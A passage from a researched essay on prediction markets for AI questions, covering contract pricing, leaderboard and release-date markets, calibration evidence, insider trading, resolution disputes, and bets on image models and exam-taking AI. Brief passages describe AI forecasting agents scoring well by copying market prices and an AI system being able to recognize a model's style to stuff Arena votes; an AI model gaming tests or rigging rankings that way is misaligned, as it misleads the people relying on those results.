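*y*(*q* − *π*)/(*π*(1 − *π*))

contracts at a price *π*, and a negative answer means selling. This is the Kelly rule in another form. At 25 cents, with a belief of 40%, Nora would buy 0.8 contracts for every dollar she owns, which takes the same 20% of her bankroll as before. Purchases balance sales only when the price equals the average belief, with each person's belief weighted by their wealth. If Nora and Tom have the same amount of money, the price is 25 cents. If Tom has three times as much, it is 17.5.

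Wolfers and Zitzewitz then tried other attitudes to risk. When they spread traders' beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was usually within a percentage point of the average belief, and the gap grew when beliefs were more spread out. Less cautious traders pushed prices towards 50 cents, which made long shots look more likely than they were. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked at the 2004 US presidential election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush cost 55 cents, and 62% of people in opinion polls thought he was more likely to win than his opponent. The average belief that fitted both figures was close to 55% under every assumption they tried.

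Their reply works well for elections, where informed people rarely differ by more than 20 points, but it is less reassuring for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's two groups were still about 20 points apart after weeks of discussion, with the sceptics close to zero. Wolfers and Zitzewitz acknowledge that prices near $0 or $1 and widely differing beliefs cause the biggest errors.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's paper something of a red herring, because people claim that market prices predict events well, and Manski didn't offer a better way to combine what traders know. That is a fair response if the goal is a forecast, but finding out what AI researchers believe, or how much they disagree, still requires asking them.

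#### Fees and thin trading

Small errors in a price can persist because nobody makes money by correcting them. Suppose "yes" costs 3 cents when the true chance is 1%. A trader can buy "no" for 97 cents and expect to gain 2 cents, or about 2%. If the contract runs for a year, a savings account would earn more, and a 2-cent fee would cancel the gain however long the contract ran.

The displayed prices may not add up to $1, even when only one outcome can win. In May 2026, Robinhood's *Top AI this week* (2026) listed Claude at 97 cents, ChatGPT and Gemini at 3 cents each, and two others at 1 cent each, for a total of $1.05. Dividing by the total gives Claude about a 92% chance, but the long shots could account for most of the excess, in which case Claude's chance would be closer to 97%.

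A price is useless as a forecast if nobody has traded at it. In July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed a related contract on an unnamed "Company B" at 50 cents with zero trading volume, so the price looks like a placeholder.

#### Waiting for the money

Suppose a contract has a 95% chance of paying $1 in four years, and savings earn 4% a year. The contract is worth 0.95/1.04⁴ today, or about 81 cents. Anyone who reads that price as a probability will underestimate the chance by about 14 percentage points.

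The matching "no" contract is subject to the same delay and has a 5% chance of paying, so it is worth only about 4 cents. The pair is therefore worth about 85 cents but costs $1 to create. If everyone agrees that the probability of "yes" is 95%, nobody will issue new contracts. People who already own "yes" may sell it for anything above 81 cents, while a new seller would need almost 96, so the price can be anywhere in between.

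For two people to create a contract and both expect to gain, they have to disagree by enough to cover the interest on the whole dollar. Over *t* years at 4%, the gap between their probabilities must be more than 1.04^*t* − 1:

| Time until payment | Smallest useful disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 percentage points |
| 4 years | 17 |
| 10 years | 48 |
| 15 years | 80 |
| 18 years | No disagreement is large enough |

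These figures apply to people who hold their contracts to the end. Someone who expects other traders to adopt their view within a year can accept a much smaller gap, but they are then betting on how those traders' opinions will change.

Some exchanges respond by paying interest on open positions. If the exchange paid 3% when savings earned 4%, the required gap over four years would fall from 17 points to about 4. Manifold has tried lending users part of the play money they had invested, so they could use it elsewhere while they waited. *Subsidizing prediction markets* (Mowshowitz, 2018) proposes compensating traders for their time and capital.

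Paying traders interest doesn't correct the price of a contract on an event that would change what money is worth to them. If traders all gave AGI a 50% chance but expected a dollar to lose three quarters of its value to them afterward, they would pay no more than 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives.

### The AI contracts on offer

AI accounts for a small share of trading on prediction markets. Asterisk estimates that sports make up roughly 90% of trading on Kalshi, and that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket.

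The main AI contracts are about which model will be ranked first on a given day. The ranking comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026) explains how Polymarket and Kalshi base different contracts on this ranking. Polymarket's traders bet on a company and can win with any of its eligible models, while Kalshi's traders bet on one named model. For the December 2026 contracts, Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. New York time on the 31st and Polymarket checks it at noon. If two companies' exact scores are also tied, Polymarket picks the company that comes first alphabetically.

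On 24 November 2026, Polymarket priced Google at 97.25% to have the top model at the end of the month, and Anthropic at 1.45%. Google had the top three models, Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon, with Carbon 11 points ahead of Argon. A bet on Google on Polymarket would pay out whichever of the three finished first, while a bet on Carbon on Kalshi would pay out only if Carbon did. Adding up Kalshi's prices for one company's models wouldn't give the chance that the company wins, because Kalshi may not have listed the winning model.

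Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms, changes to the leaderboard after the contract expires don't count. Separate Kalshi terms cover a contract that pays if a company has the top model on any day before a set date. That condition is easier to meet than leading on the last day, so the contract should cost more.

| Month | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume | Kalshi winner | Kalshi volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
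| December 2025 | Google | $36.3 million | Gemini 3 Pro | $471,000 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $22.5 million | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.2 million |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | $22.3 million | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $56,000 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | $8.2 million | None of the listed models | $1.7 million |
| October 2026 | Google | $4.2 million | None of the listed models | $97,000 |

Polymarket's monthly totals from August 2025 to October 2026 add up to about $202 million, and Kalshi's to about $12 million, according to figures DeFi Rate collected from the exchanges. Asterisk counted only $25 million on such questions, but it had filtered its set of markets for usefulness, and the set ended in early March 2026.

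Trading volume is a poor measure of how much thought went into a price. Accrue's *Which company has the best AI model end of January* breaks down Polymarket's $29 million in volume for January 2026, of which $7.5 million was on Meituan, a Chinese delivery company that did not come close to winning. Much of this may have come from people collecting a fraction of a cent for betting against an outcome they considered impossible. Kalshi counts every contract as $1 of volume, even one that sold for 3 cents.

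#### Release dates

People also bet on the next release from a well-known company. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week. In March 2026, PredictMarketCap showed a 58% chance that GPT-5.5 would be released by April and an 89% chance by June. Another contract asked whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 before the video game Grand Theft Auto VI came out. It had drawn $611,000, with "yes" at 58.5%.

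A contract's wording has to distinguish a release from an announcement. Struct's *Will OpenAI release a new frontier model on December 9* reproduces the terms of a Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI would release such a model on 9 December 2025. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join counted as a release, but a closed beta did not. OpenAI also had to describe the model as one of its most capable. Only 142 people traded the contract, for a total of $57,000. Interest in releases is evidently spread over many contracts with slightly different dates.

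#### Distant dates

Trading falls off sharply when the date is further away. In July 2026, Polymarket's contracts on which company would have the best model at the end of that month drew $8.2 million. Orrery showed volumes of just $1,400 for Google and $194 for OpenAI on the same question for the end of December, five months later.

An AGI contract for 2036 would be much less attractive. By the calculation above, two traders who planned to hold it to the end would need to disagree by 48 points. They would also have to agree on a definition, and the buyer would have to want dollars after AGI. People do bet on AGI, but Metaculus and Manifold suit questions with distant dates better. Manifold also lets users write their own questions, which is how deBoer's conditions and the Olympiad forecast became markets without an exchange having to expect a profit from them.

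Contracts that attract traders may be of little use to anyone else. Asterisk questions whether Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI would help a company choosing an AI supplier or an official writing rules. A week is too short for most decisions, and Arena measures voters' preferences rather than performance on objective tasks. A 97% price on Google also doesn't indicate when AI will be able to run a research project.

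### What a market needs

Mowshowitz, a writer who has worked as a trader, lists five conditions for a successful market, and they account for most of this pattern.

The event a market prices has to be well defined. Asking which model ranks first on a public leaderboard at a stated hour is about as clear as an AI question can be, even if ranking first is an odd definition of "best". The arrival of AGI is much harder to define.

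A contract should also resolve quickly so that traders can reuse their money, as contracts on monthly rankings do. A long contract can partly make up for the delay if it has enough buyers and sellers for traders to close their positions whenever they like, but a new contract has to attract those buyers and sellers first.

A contract needs to be likely to resolve, because traders gain nothing from researching a bet that is cancelled. Suppose traders can bet on whether AI investment will fall if Congress passes a licensing law, and everyone gets their money back if the law doesn't pass. If the law has a 10% chance of passing, a trader who studies the question carefully has a 90% chance of wasting the effort. Many of the most useful questions about AI policy have this form.

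Traders also stay away when they might be trading against insiders, a problem called adverse selection. Staff at OpenAI know its release plans, so if a contract on a release next week looks cheap to an outsider, the seller may be someone who knows there will be no release. A contract on AGI in 2036 has less of this problem, because nobody has inside information about most of what will decide it.

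The last condition is disagreement and interest, and AI questions have plenty of both at every horizon. Markets on company rankings also attract people who want to back a favourite, which draws better-informed traders to bet against them. A long-run AGI contract therefore easily meets two of Mowshowitz's conditions, and fails mainly because it is slow to resolve and hard to define.

Subsidies can help with some of this, and Mowshowitz suggests paying for clear rules and prompt payouts as well as for capital. Subsidizing a market on a distant date is expensive, since paying 4% interest for ten years on 100,000 pairs of contracts would cost about $48,000, before any payment for research. He also warns that a careless subsidy encourages wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to collect a reward. A bonus for trading volume encourages this, but Hanson's formula doesn't, because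 a trader who pushes the price up and then back down gets back exactly what they paid.

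## How well technology markets have worked

Researchers usually check the accuracy of a market's prices by measuring calibration. In a well-calibrated market, events priced at 20 cents happen about 20% of the time. Measuring calibration requires hundreds of finished contracts, and few people have collected that many on technology.

Pennock, Lawrence and colleagues (2001) tested prices on the Foresight Exchange, the play-money website where Hanson's idea was first tried. They took 161 expired claims, many of them about science and technology, and looked up each one's price 30 days before its deadline. They then sorted the claims into six groups by price and found that the share that came true in each group matched the prices well. According to Discover's *Shares of Julia Roberts Closing Up Nine Points*, claims priced at 20 cents came true about 20% of the time and those priced at 80 cents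 about 80% of the time, which Pennock credited to informed players who wanted to show off.

That result is encouraging for a game played without money, but the sample was too small to reveal a moderate bias. The 161 claims were split into six groups, averaging about 27 each. If the true frequency in a group of that size was 20%, the observed frequency could easily have been anywhere from 5% to 35% by chance. Forecasting is also easy thirty days before the deadline, because a machine that nobody has built by then will rarely appear in time. Players did worse on a longer-range claim, pricing the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, by 2005 at 77 cents. Physicists didn't find it until 2012.

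### Prices far from the deadline

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, used a much larger sample of 1,787 markets and 512,612 trades from Intrade, a real-money exchange that has since closed. Some markets depended on each other, such as those on rival candidates for one office, so they grouped them into 597 competitions. They sampled ten trades from each to keep the presidential elections from dominating the sample.

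| Price | How often the event happened, all markets | Political markets only |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80 cents | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Prices were too close to 50 cents, a pattern called the favourite–longshot bias. The bias was stronger when the deadline was more than 100 days away. Page and Clemen attribute this to the wait for payment. Suppose a contract costs 80 cents and traders want a 10% return for tying up their money. They will buy only if they think the event's chance is above 88%. Betting against the event costs 20 cents, so they will do that only if they think its chance is below 78%. Traders with estimates between 78% and 88% stay out. Most of them would have bought if they hadn't needed the return, so the price falls towards 50 cents.

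Page and Clemen's theory doesn't fully explain how people traded. If all traders wanted a 10% return, nobody would pay more than 91 cents for any contract, but some people did, and prices close to $0 and $1 were quite accurate. Page and Clemen suggest that some people trading at those prices were gambling for fun or trying to influence what others believed.

The study provides little evidence about technology. Sports and political markets lasted about eight months on average. All the others, including those on economic figures and the Academy Awards, lasted 42 days on average and never more than 107, so the evidence about long waits comes almost entirely from sport and politics. Someone who sees a driverless-lorry contract at 20 cents, several years before its deadline, might guess that the real chance is nearer 15%. Even that correction is doubtful for a contract on AGI, because traders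 who expect money to lose its value after AGI arrives will pay too little for "yes".

Newer research hasn't filled this gap. Prices on more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts show the same bias against favourites and become more accurate near closing. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) compares calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket by subject, but it puts Polymarket's technology launches under "Other", which it leaves out of the comparison.

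The strongest recent result is about the 2024 US elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the markets forecast the national presidential race better than every poll-based model, and that Kalshi also beat the models in the state and Senate races. State results tend to move together, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent races would. However, a trader who used the polling website FiveThirtyEight's forecast for control of the House of Representatives to bet against Kalshi's prices would have made 32 cents per dollar staked. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and attracted little money, were less accurate than its others. Most AI questions with distant dates also attract little money.

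### The Olympiad price

The price in the market on an AI winning Olympiad gold, which grew out of the forecasts by Christiano and Yudkowsky, rose over several years. In November 2021, Metaculus users put the chance of a similar feat at about 8%. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems came within a point of a gold medal, and a trader on Manifold later posted an order to buy "yes" at 70%. The price was above 80% by the time traders were discussing OpenAI's o3 models, announced in December 2024. One commenter on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* called a jump to 85% "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago".

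The usual accuracy measure, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so a perfect score is zero. A forecast of 82% for something that happens scores 0.03, while a forecast of 8% scores 0.85. By this measure, Manifold's traders did well in the last months before the contest, but they deserve less credit for foresight because the price rose after a widely reported near miss. The market was mainly useful for collecting the public evidence into one number that people could look up.

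The price also depended on how traders expected Christiano and Yudkowsky to rule. Traders argued about whether a new model that scored gold on the 2024 paper would count, and one who expected it not to count bet 10,000 units of play money on "no". Christiano ended the argument by saying that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. Traders whose position depended on the July result still had to wait until Manifold resolved the market on 9 December.

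### A forecast that stays two years away

Metaculus has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. Its users stake no money. In August 2025 their median date was in 2027, and by July 2026 it had moved to August 2028. It would be easy to conclude that forecasters had seen AI slow down, but the criteria suggest another explanation. A single system has to:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver prize in the Loebner contest, an annual competition for chatbots
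- score at least 90% on a test of ambiguous pronouns
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

These requirements were sensible in 2020, but the Loebner contest last ran in 2019. A model that wins Olympiad gold can do school mathematics, but companies train their models on huge amounts of web text, which includes many SAT papers, so hardly any could show that their model was trained on fewer than ten. Companies earn nothing by training a model that meets this condition, or by timing it on an old video game. The answer now depends largely on whether somebody runs the tests and how strictly Metaculus interprets its wording.

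The change in the date fits this explanation. If the earlier median was around the middle of 2027, it was about two years away in August 2025 and still about two years away in July 2026. Someone who always gives the event a 29% chance of happening within the next year will have a median two years away for as long as it doesn't happen, so their date will slip by a year every year even if they learn nothing about AI. Metaculus users may not reason this way, but the slip alone isn't evidence that AI has become less capable or that progress has slowed.

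Metaculus also has a question about a stronger form of AGI, and its forecast date has moved in the opposite direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the median forecast as about 2070 in 2020 and 2033 in early 2026, and cautions that the question's criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions of AGI. Metaculus reports good calibration on its resolved questions, but that record doesn't show that either date is accurate. If 2033 is about right, forecasters in 2020 were wrong by decades, and they had no resolved AGI questions to learn from.

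### Trading on a company's secrets

Some of the most accurate forecasts of AI release dates may have come from people who already knew the dates. In November 2025 an account called AlphaRaccoon won over $150,000 on Polymarket by picking the exact launch day of Google's Gemini 3.0, according to Gizmodo's *Polymarket User Accused of $1 Million Insider Trade on Google Search Markets*. The account later made more than $1 million in under a day by betting on Google's list of the year's top searches. Drew's report describes the same pattern at OpenAI, where accounts profited by betting that GPT-5.2 would be released by 13 December. It launched on the 11th.

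OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which relays a report by *Wired*. The data company Unusual Whales had also flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around OpenAI events since March 2023. It looked for signs such as new accounts making large bets. A well-timed bet doesn't prove that someone had inside information, so lucky outsiders may have held some of the 77 positions.

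In the other case, federal prosecutors charged a Google engineer in May 2026 with fraud and money laundering. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he was AlphaRaccoon and gained more than $1.2 million by using confidential information. According to Sidley's *Prediction Market Insider Trading Revisited* (2026), the charges concern the search rankings and do not allege that he cheated on the Gemini bet.

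#### What the law covers

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, filed its own complaint against the engineer on the same day. According to National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets*, the CFTC must show that a trader misused information in breach of a duty to whoever supplied it, such as an employer. It can't rely on the duty that company insiders owe to shareholders in the stock market, because a contract on a release date has no shareholders.

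An OpenAI engineer who bets on a secret launch date would fit that description. OpenAI would be harder to accuse if it bet on its own launch, because it would own the information. However, moving the launch to win the bet could count as manipulation. The CFTC has brought four such cases, none of them about an AI release. Defendants have argued that US law doesn't reach trades made abroad, and that some of these contracts fall outside the CFTC's powers.

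Some exchanges are stricter than the law requires, according to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026). Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi used to court people with inside knowledge, on the grounds that their trades were a useful signal. Polymarket now has a team of 16 investigators, KJZZ's *Polymarket has investigated 'dozens' of election-related cases* (2026) reports. Polymarket's US exchange checks users' identities, but its larger international one lets people trade with cryptocurrency and without giving their names. Kalshi blocks campaign staff from election markets, though at least one staffer evaded the block. It has also hired a former FBI agent to run its first anti-money-laundering team, according to KJZZ's *Kalshi taps former FBI agent to fight against money laundering* (2026).

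Insider trading can improve forecasts, as its defenders have long argued. If an employee who knows that a model will launch on Thursday buys at 40 cents until the price reaches 80, everyone else gets a better forecast. But a few days' notice helps hardly anyone plan, and the employee's profit comes from outsiders, who may then stop trading. If they do, contracts on the arrival of AGI lose those traders too, although such contracts gain little from insiders.

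### Who decides, and what a cheat could change

| Platform | Who decides the outcome | What users risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | The exchange, under the contract's published rules | Money |
| Polymarket (international) | Holders of a cryptocurrency token, if a dispute goes to a vote | Money |
| Manifold | Usually the user who wrote the question, sometimes Manifold | Play money |
| Metaculus | The platform's staff | Points and reputation |

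On Polymarket's international exchange, someone proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit, and the proposal stands unless another person challenges it in time. If the challenges continue, holders of a token called UMA vote on the outcome. They earn rewards for voting with the majority, which gives them a reason to guess how others will vote. Some may also have bet on the contract.

Manifold's usual method is simpler but depends on one person, the market's creator. A second Olympiad market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), covered only models the public could use. Its creator resolved it to "no" on 29 July, citing tests in which no such model came close to gold. A trader objected that a new paper seemed to show an older model reaching gold with clever prompts. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution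 20 times, and that anyone who knows the answers can nudge a model towards them. The creator promised to pay "yes" bettors twice their lost winnings if the same prompts also produced a gold or near-gold result in 2026.

The ruling was reasonable and the remedy generous, but this market had about 35 traders. The same disagreement would have been much uglier with a few million dollars at stake. The question's wording didn't define what counts as help, so the creator had to decide, and traders could easily have read it the other way.

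People can also tamper with whatever settles a contract, which for the largest AI contracts is the public vote on Arena. The 11-point gap between Google's two best models in November 2026 means the leader would win only about 51.6% of direct comparisons between them. If a model had won half of 5,000 votes against average opponents, roughly 160 extra wins would raise its score by 11 points. A cheat would have to get past Arena's filters and recognize the model from its answers, since voters see the names only after voting. But 160 is a small number of votes for a contract on which people trade millions of dollars.

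Companies have reasons to climb the ranking even if nobody bets on it. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had tuned for conversation, but it released a different version to the public. This distorted the ranking, so a trader who correctly judged which company had the most capable model could still have lost money.

### Does anyone use the forecasts?

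Marcus Abramovitch was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and has made tens of thousands of dollars on Polymarket, but he now thinks forecasting is overrated. In his 2026 essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, he estimates that effective altruist donors, who try to do the most good per dollar, have spent close to $100 million on it. He can point to results from other charitable spending, such as hens living outside cages and children saved from malaria by bed nets, but not to important decisions that forecasts improved.

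Abramovitch thinks people started with a tool they enjoyed and then looked for problems to use it on. If forecasts were valuable, he argues, funders would mostly pay for teams or markets that answer particular questions, but they have paid for platforms and software instead. He also thinks forecasting is a trap for clever people, because moving a price from 57% to 53% feels like useful work.

The most concrete reply came from a reader who had used markets on nuclear war to set the threshold for evacuating a conference centre and to decide how many emergency bags to keep there. Abramovitch found this interesting but didn't change his mind. Another reader said such prices are probably too low, because a winning bet on nuclear war may be worthless. If money would be useless after a quarter of nuclear wars, a contract paying $1 on a war with a true chance of 4% would trade at about 3 cents. Anyone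 using the market to plan an escape would need to allow for this discount.

Another defence of markets was that they have made the news media more sensible than in 2016, when some outlets gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning. Critics answered that markets priced her victory at 83 and 91 cents that October, while Nate Silver's website gave her a 68% chance on the eve of the vote. They asked for a direct comparison with today's larger markets. The 2024 results provide one and favour the markets, but they don't show that better forecasts led to better decisions.

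A reader who had moved from numerical forecasts to longer written analysis agreed that the record so far isn't great, but expected forecasting to become more useful as AGI gets closer, because important questions should be easier to define and there should be more recent trends to work from. Defenders also argue that forecasting should be compared with think tanks, whose influence is equally hard to trace, and that some of the decisions forecasts have informed are confidential. The comparison with think tanks is fair, but the confidential cases, which may be real, can't persuade anyone who can't see them.

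Abramovitch is right to ask for decisions, especially about AI timelines, where people constantly quote dates but seldom say what they would do differently if the dates moved. The evacuation plan is a better model because someone chose an action and the price that would trigger it before the price moved. A haulage firm could likewise decide in advance to stop training new drivers if Nora's lorry contract rises above 60 cents. A market may still be accurate if nobody has linked it to an action in this way, but its purpose is hard to identify.

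### Cheaper forecasters

In 2026 an AI forecaster won one of the seasonal Metaculus Cups, tournaments on current events that last a few months. If such systems are as good as this result suggests, many small markets could run with much less human attention. In the earlier example of Hanson's automated market maker, a trader could earn only about $2 by correcting the price, but an AI system that could research the question for 50 cents would still make a profit.

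A sponsor would have to risk about $17,000 to pay for five hours of human research on one question, and could run about 250 of these small markets for the same amount. Markets like Kalshi's thinly traded ones on House districts should benefit, since weak incentives probably caused their errors. Nora could have an AI system read everything she writes about lorries and place small bets for her, which would give her a betting record without her having to answer any challenges. But other traders' systems could read the same articles, so she shouldn't expect to make much money.

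AI systems can also help to write the questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) used AI agents to write 292 candidates. The researchers released 254, discarded 31 and left 7 unresolved. A failure rate of 13% is tolerable if someone checks the questions before people bet on them. The researchers also compared AI forecasts with the market's on Polymarket questions, and for some of the tests they blocked access to prediction-market sites. Without such a block, an agent can score well by copying the price. Copying only spoils the result of a test, but if everyone in a market copies the price, nobody contributes any information.

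Even if each does its own research, a thousand AI traders may add much less information to a market price than a thousand people would. If most of them run on the same three or four models, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the price will look like a broad consensus when it is closer to a handful of opinions. Their record is also limited to short-range questions. Those in that benchmark covered events 2 to 184 days ahead, and a seasonal tournament covers a similar range, so neither tests whether an AI system can forecast the 2030s.

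Cheap research doesn't shorten the wait for a contract that pays in 2036, make the winnings worth more after AGI, or settle what counts as AGI. It also makes cheating cheaper, because an AI system that can research a question for 50 cents can probably also learn to recognize a model's style and vote for that model repeatedly on Arena.

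## Deciding who won, and what the result shows

An exchange decides the outcome of its own contracts, but two people with a private bet have to agree on how to decide theirs. They can look up a published figure, ask a judge they named in advance, or rely on the loser to concede.

Even when a bet can be settled with public data, someone has to remember to check the result. Econlib's *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan* describes a 2011 bet on official education statistics. The loser wondered why he hadn't heard from Caplan, so he checked and found that he had lost and that Caplan had misremembered the end date by a year. He then announced the loss himself.

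People can agree on the facts and still argue about what a bet meant. In 2008, Caplan bet that no large member country would officially leave the European Union before 1 January 2020. After Britain voted to leave in June 2016, readers of a post by Caplan (2016) disagreed about whether he had already lost. One told him that politicians routinely ignored voters and that this didn't change the bet. Another replied that Caplan had bet on whether Britain would leave, not on whether it intended to. The second reader was right about the terms. Caplan won because Britain left on 31 January 2020, a month after the deadline.

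### Alexander's image bet

In June 2022 Scott Alexander experimented with DALL-E 2, an image generator from OpenAI. It could draw everything he asked for but often combined the parts wrongly, such as by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of a fox. Researchers call the ability to combine parts correctly compositionality. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these mistakes, perhaps within months. A commenter called Vitor thought the mistakes showed that the system had no internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem might be as hard as building human-level AI.

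They bet $100 at even odds on five pictures. Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms:

- **Stained glass:** a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth
- **Oil painting:** a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- **Digital art:** a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- **3D render:** an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick
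- **Pixel art:** a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025, they would use the best model available, which Alexander could choose, to generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three prompts produced an image correct in every detail. Gwern would judge if they disagreed.

As with benchmarks, repeated attempts make the test much easier than it looks. If the attempts are independent, a model that gets only one image in five right on each prompt would still pass the test 99% of the time.

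#### A victory after three months

In September 2022, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed the cat, llama and basketball prompts. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced the humans with robots. He argued that this made the farmer harder to recognize and that he should give the model some leeway. Another Google model, Parti, had passed two prompts and got a third right in the eleventh image, one more than the bet allowed.

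Many readers disagreed with his marking. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had ten of its workers rate the pictures. According to Surge AI, nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama, partly over whether the object near its tail was a bell. None of them thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly met the terms, and Alexander withdrew his claim. (Surge AI also gives the stake as $3,000, but Alexander's own account says $100.)

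Chen tested newer models in January 2024, and DALL-E 3 passed on two prompts. Alexander reports that prediction market users had put the chance of a win in 2023 at 62%, and some of them insulted Chen when he ruled against it. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but the question resolved to no. The forecasters may have correctly predicted how good the models would be but underestimated how strict Chen would be.

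By late 2024 two people had tested Imagen 3, a newer Google model. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a forum post, scored it four out of five, using only four images for each prompt. Alexander gave a separate set of Imagen 3 pictures three out of five, because the raven picture wasn't stained glass and the fox had no lipstick. Either score would have won the bet. Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline.

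| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen, same pictures | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt. The only doubt was whether the basketball was red or orange, and Gwern accepted it as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander announced his win in July.

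Vitor conceded, but complained about how Alexander had behaved. Alexander acknowledged in *Open Thread 390* that he had changed the terms to allow robots, claimed victory, retracted the claim, apologized for it and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He agreed that this was bad behaviour and apologized.

The 2022 dispute was avoidable. The terms named a judge, but Alexander announced the result before asking for a ruling. Bettors can prevent this by agreeing that neither will announce a result until the other has seen the evidence and had a week to reply.

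#### Marcus's objection

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had argued for years that systems like DALL-E don't understand compositionality, or how wholes are built from parts. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he accepts that Alexander won but denies that AI has mastered compositionality. He accuses Alexander of choosing a weak opponent and then treating that win as an answer to the stronger argument.

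His main evidence is that new prompts still failed. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it got something wrong in each of four attempts. He also suspected that the bet's prompts had been included in training data, since they had been public for three years.

Alexander replied that anyone could see GPT-4o succeed on new prompts of about the same difficulty. Marcus himself had reported one such success, when the model correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. GPT-4o therefore probably hadn't just memorized the five scenes. But Alexander had also found that it failed on a harder prompt about a fox with a newspaper, a basketball and a raven. It had learned to combine a few objects but still made mistakes with more complicated scenes.

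Some of the failures that Marcus pointed out didn't last long. In June 2025, Marcus reported in *Image generation* that Google's Imagen 4 had failed in all four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut. In April 2026, Simon Willison posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. One picture can't show how often the model gets such scenes right, but it shows that the model can draw a horse riding an astronaut.

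Marcus offered Alexander another bet, that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This bet is closer to what Marcus believes, but they would need to define "easy" with a number. They could ask a third person to write 50 new prompts, keep them secret until the test, and count how many the model gets right on the first attempt. Using new, secret prompts would guard against memorization, and counting only first attempts would remove the generous allowance of ten images.

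### Caplan's exams

Caplan gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm exam in labour economics, and it got a D. He thought at least 95% of new technologies were hugely overpromised, and saw the excitement about AI as closer to mass hysteria. Barnett disagreed, and they made a bet in January 2023. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, sets out the terms:

- By 30 January 2029 Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects. It may take each exam once.
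- Caplan grades the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six.
- Each side stakes $500, and Barnett paid his in advance.
- If Barnett thinks an exam or its grading was unfair, he can appeal to Alex Tabarrok or another economist they both accept. That person can replace the exam with an earlier one, but if they exclude more than four, the bet is off.

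As in his bet with Karnofsky, Caplan judges his own bet, but here Barnett can appeal. The payment clause is less carefully written. It requires Caplan to pay Barnett $500 if the AI does well, but doesn't mention returning the $500 that Barnett has already paid. Caplan presumably must return that too, since otherwise Barnett could at best get his own money back.

#### An A in three months

GPT-4 came out that March, and a reader used it to retake the same exam. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. An A required 60. It lost the most marks on an answer about licensing car mechanics, which missed that wages rise when supply falls and demand doesn't. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett graded the exam separately and also gave GPT-4 an A, though not by a huge margin. He wasn't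 sure it was good enough to win the bet.

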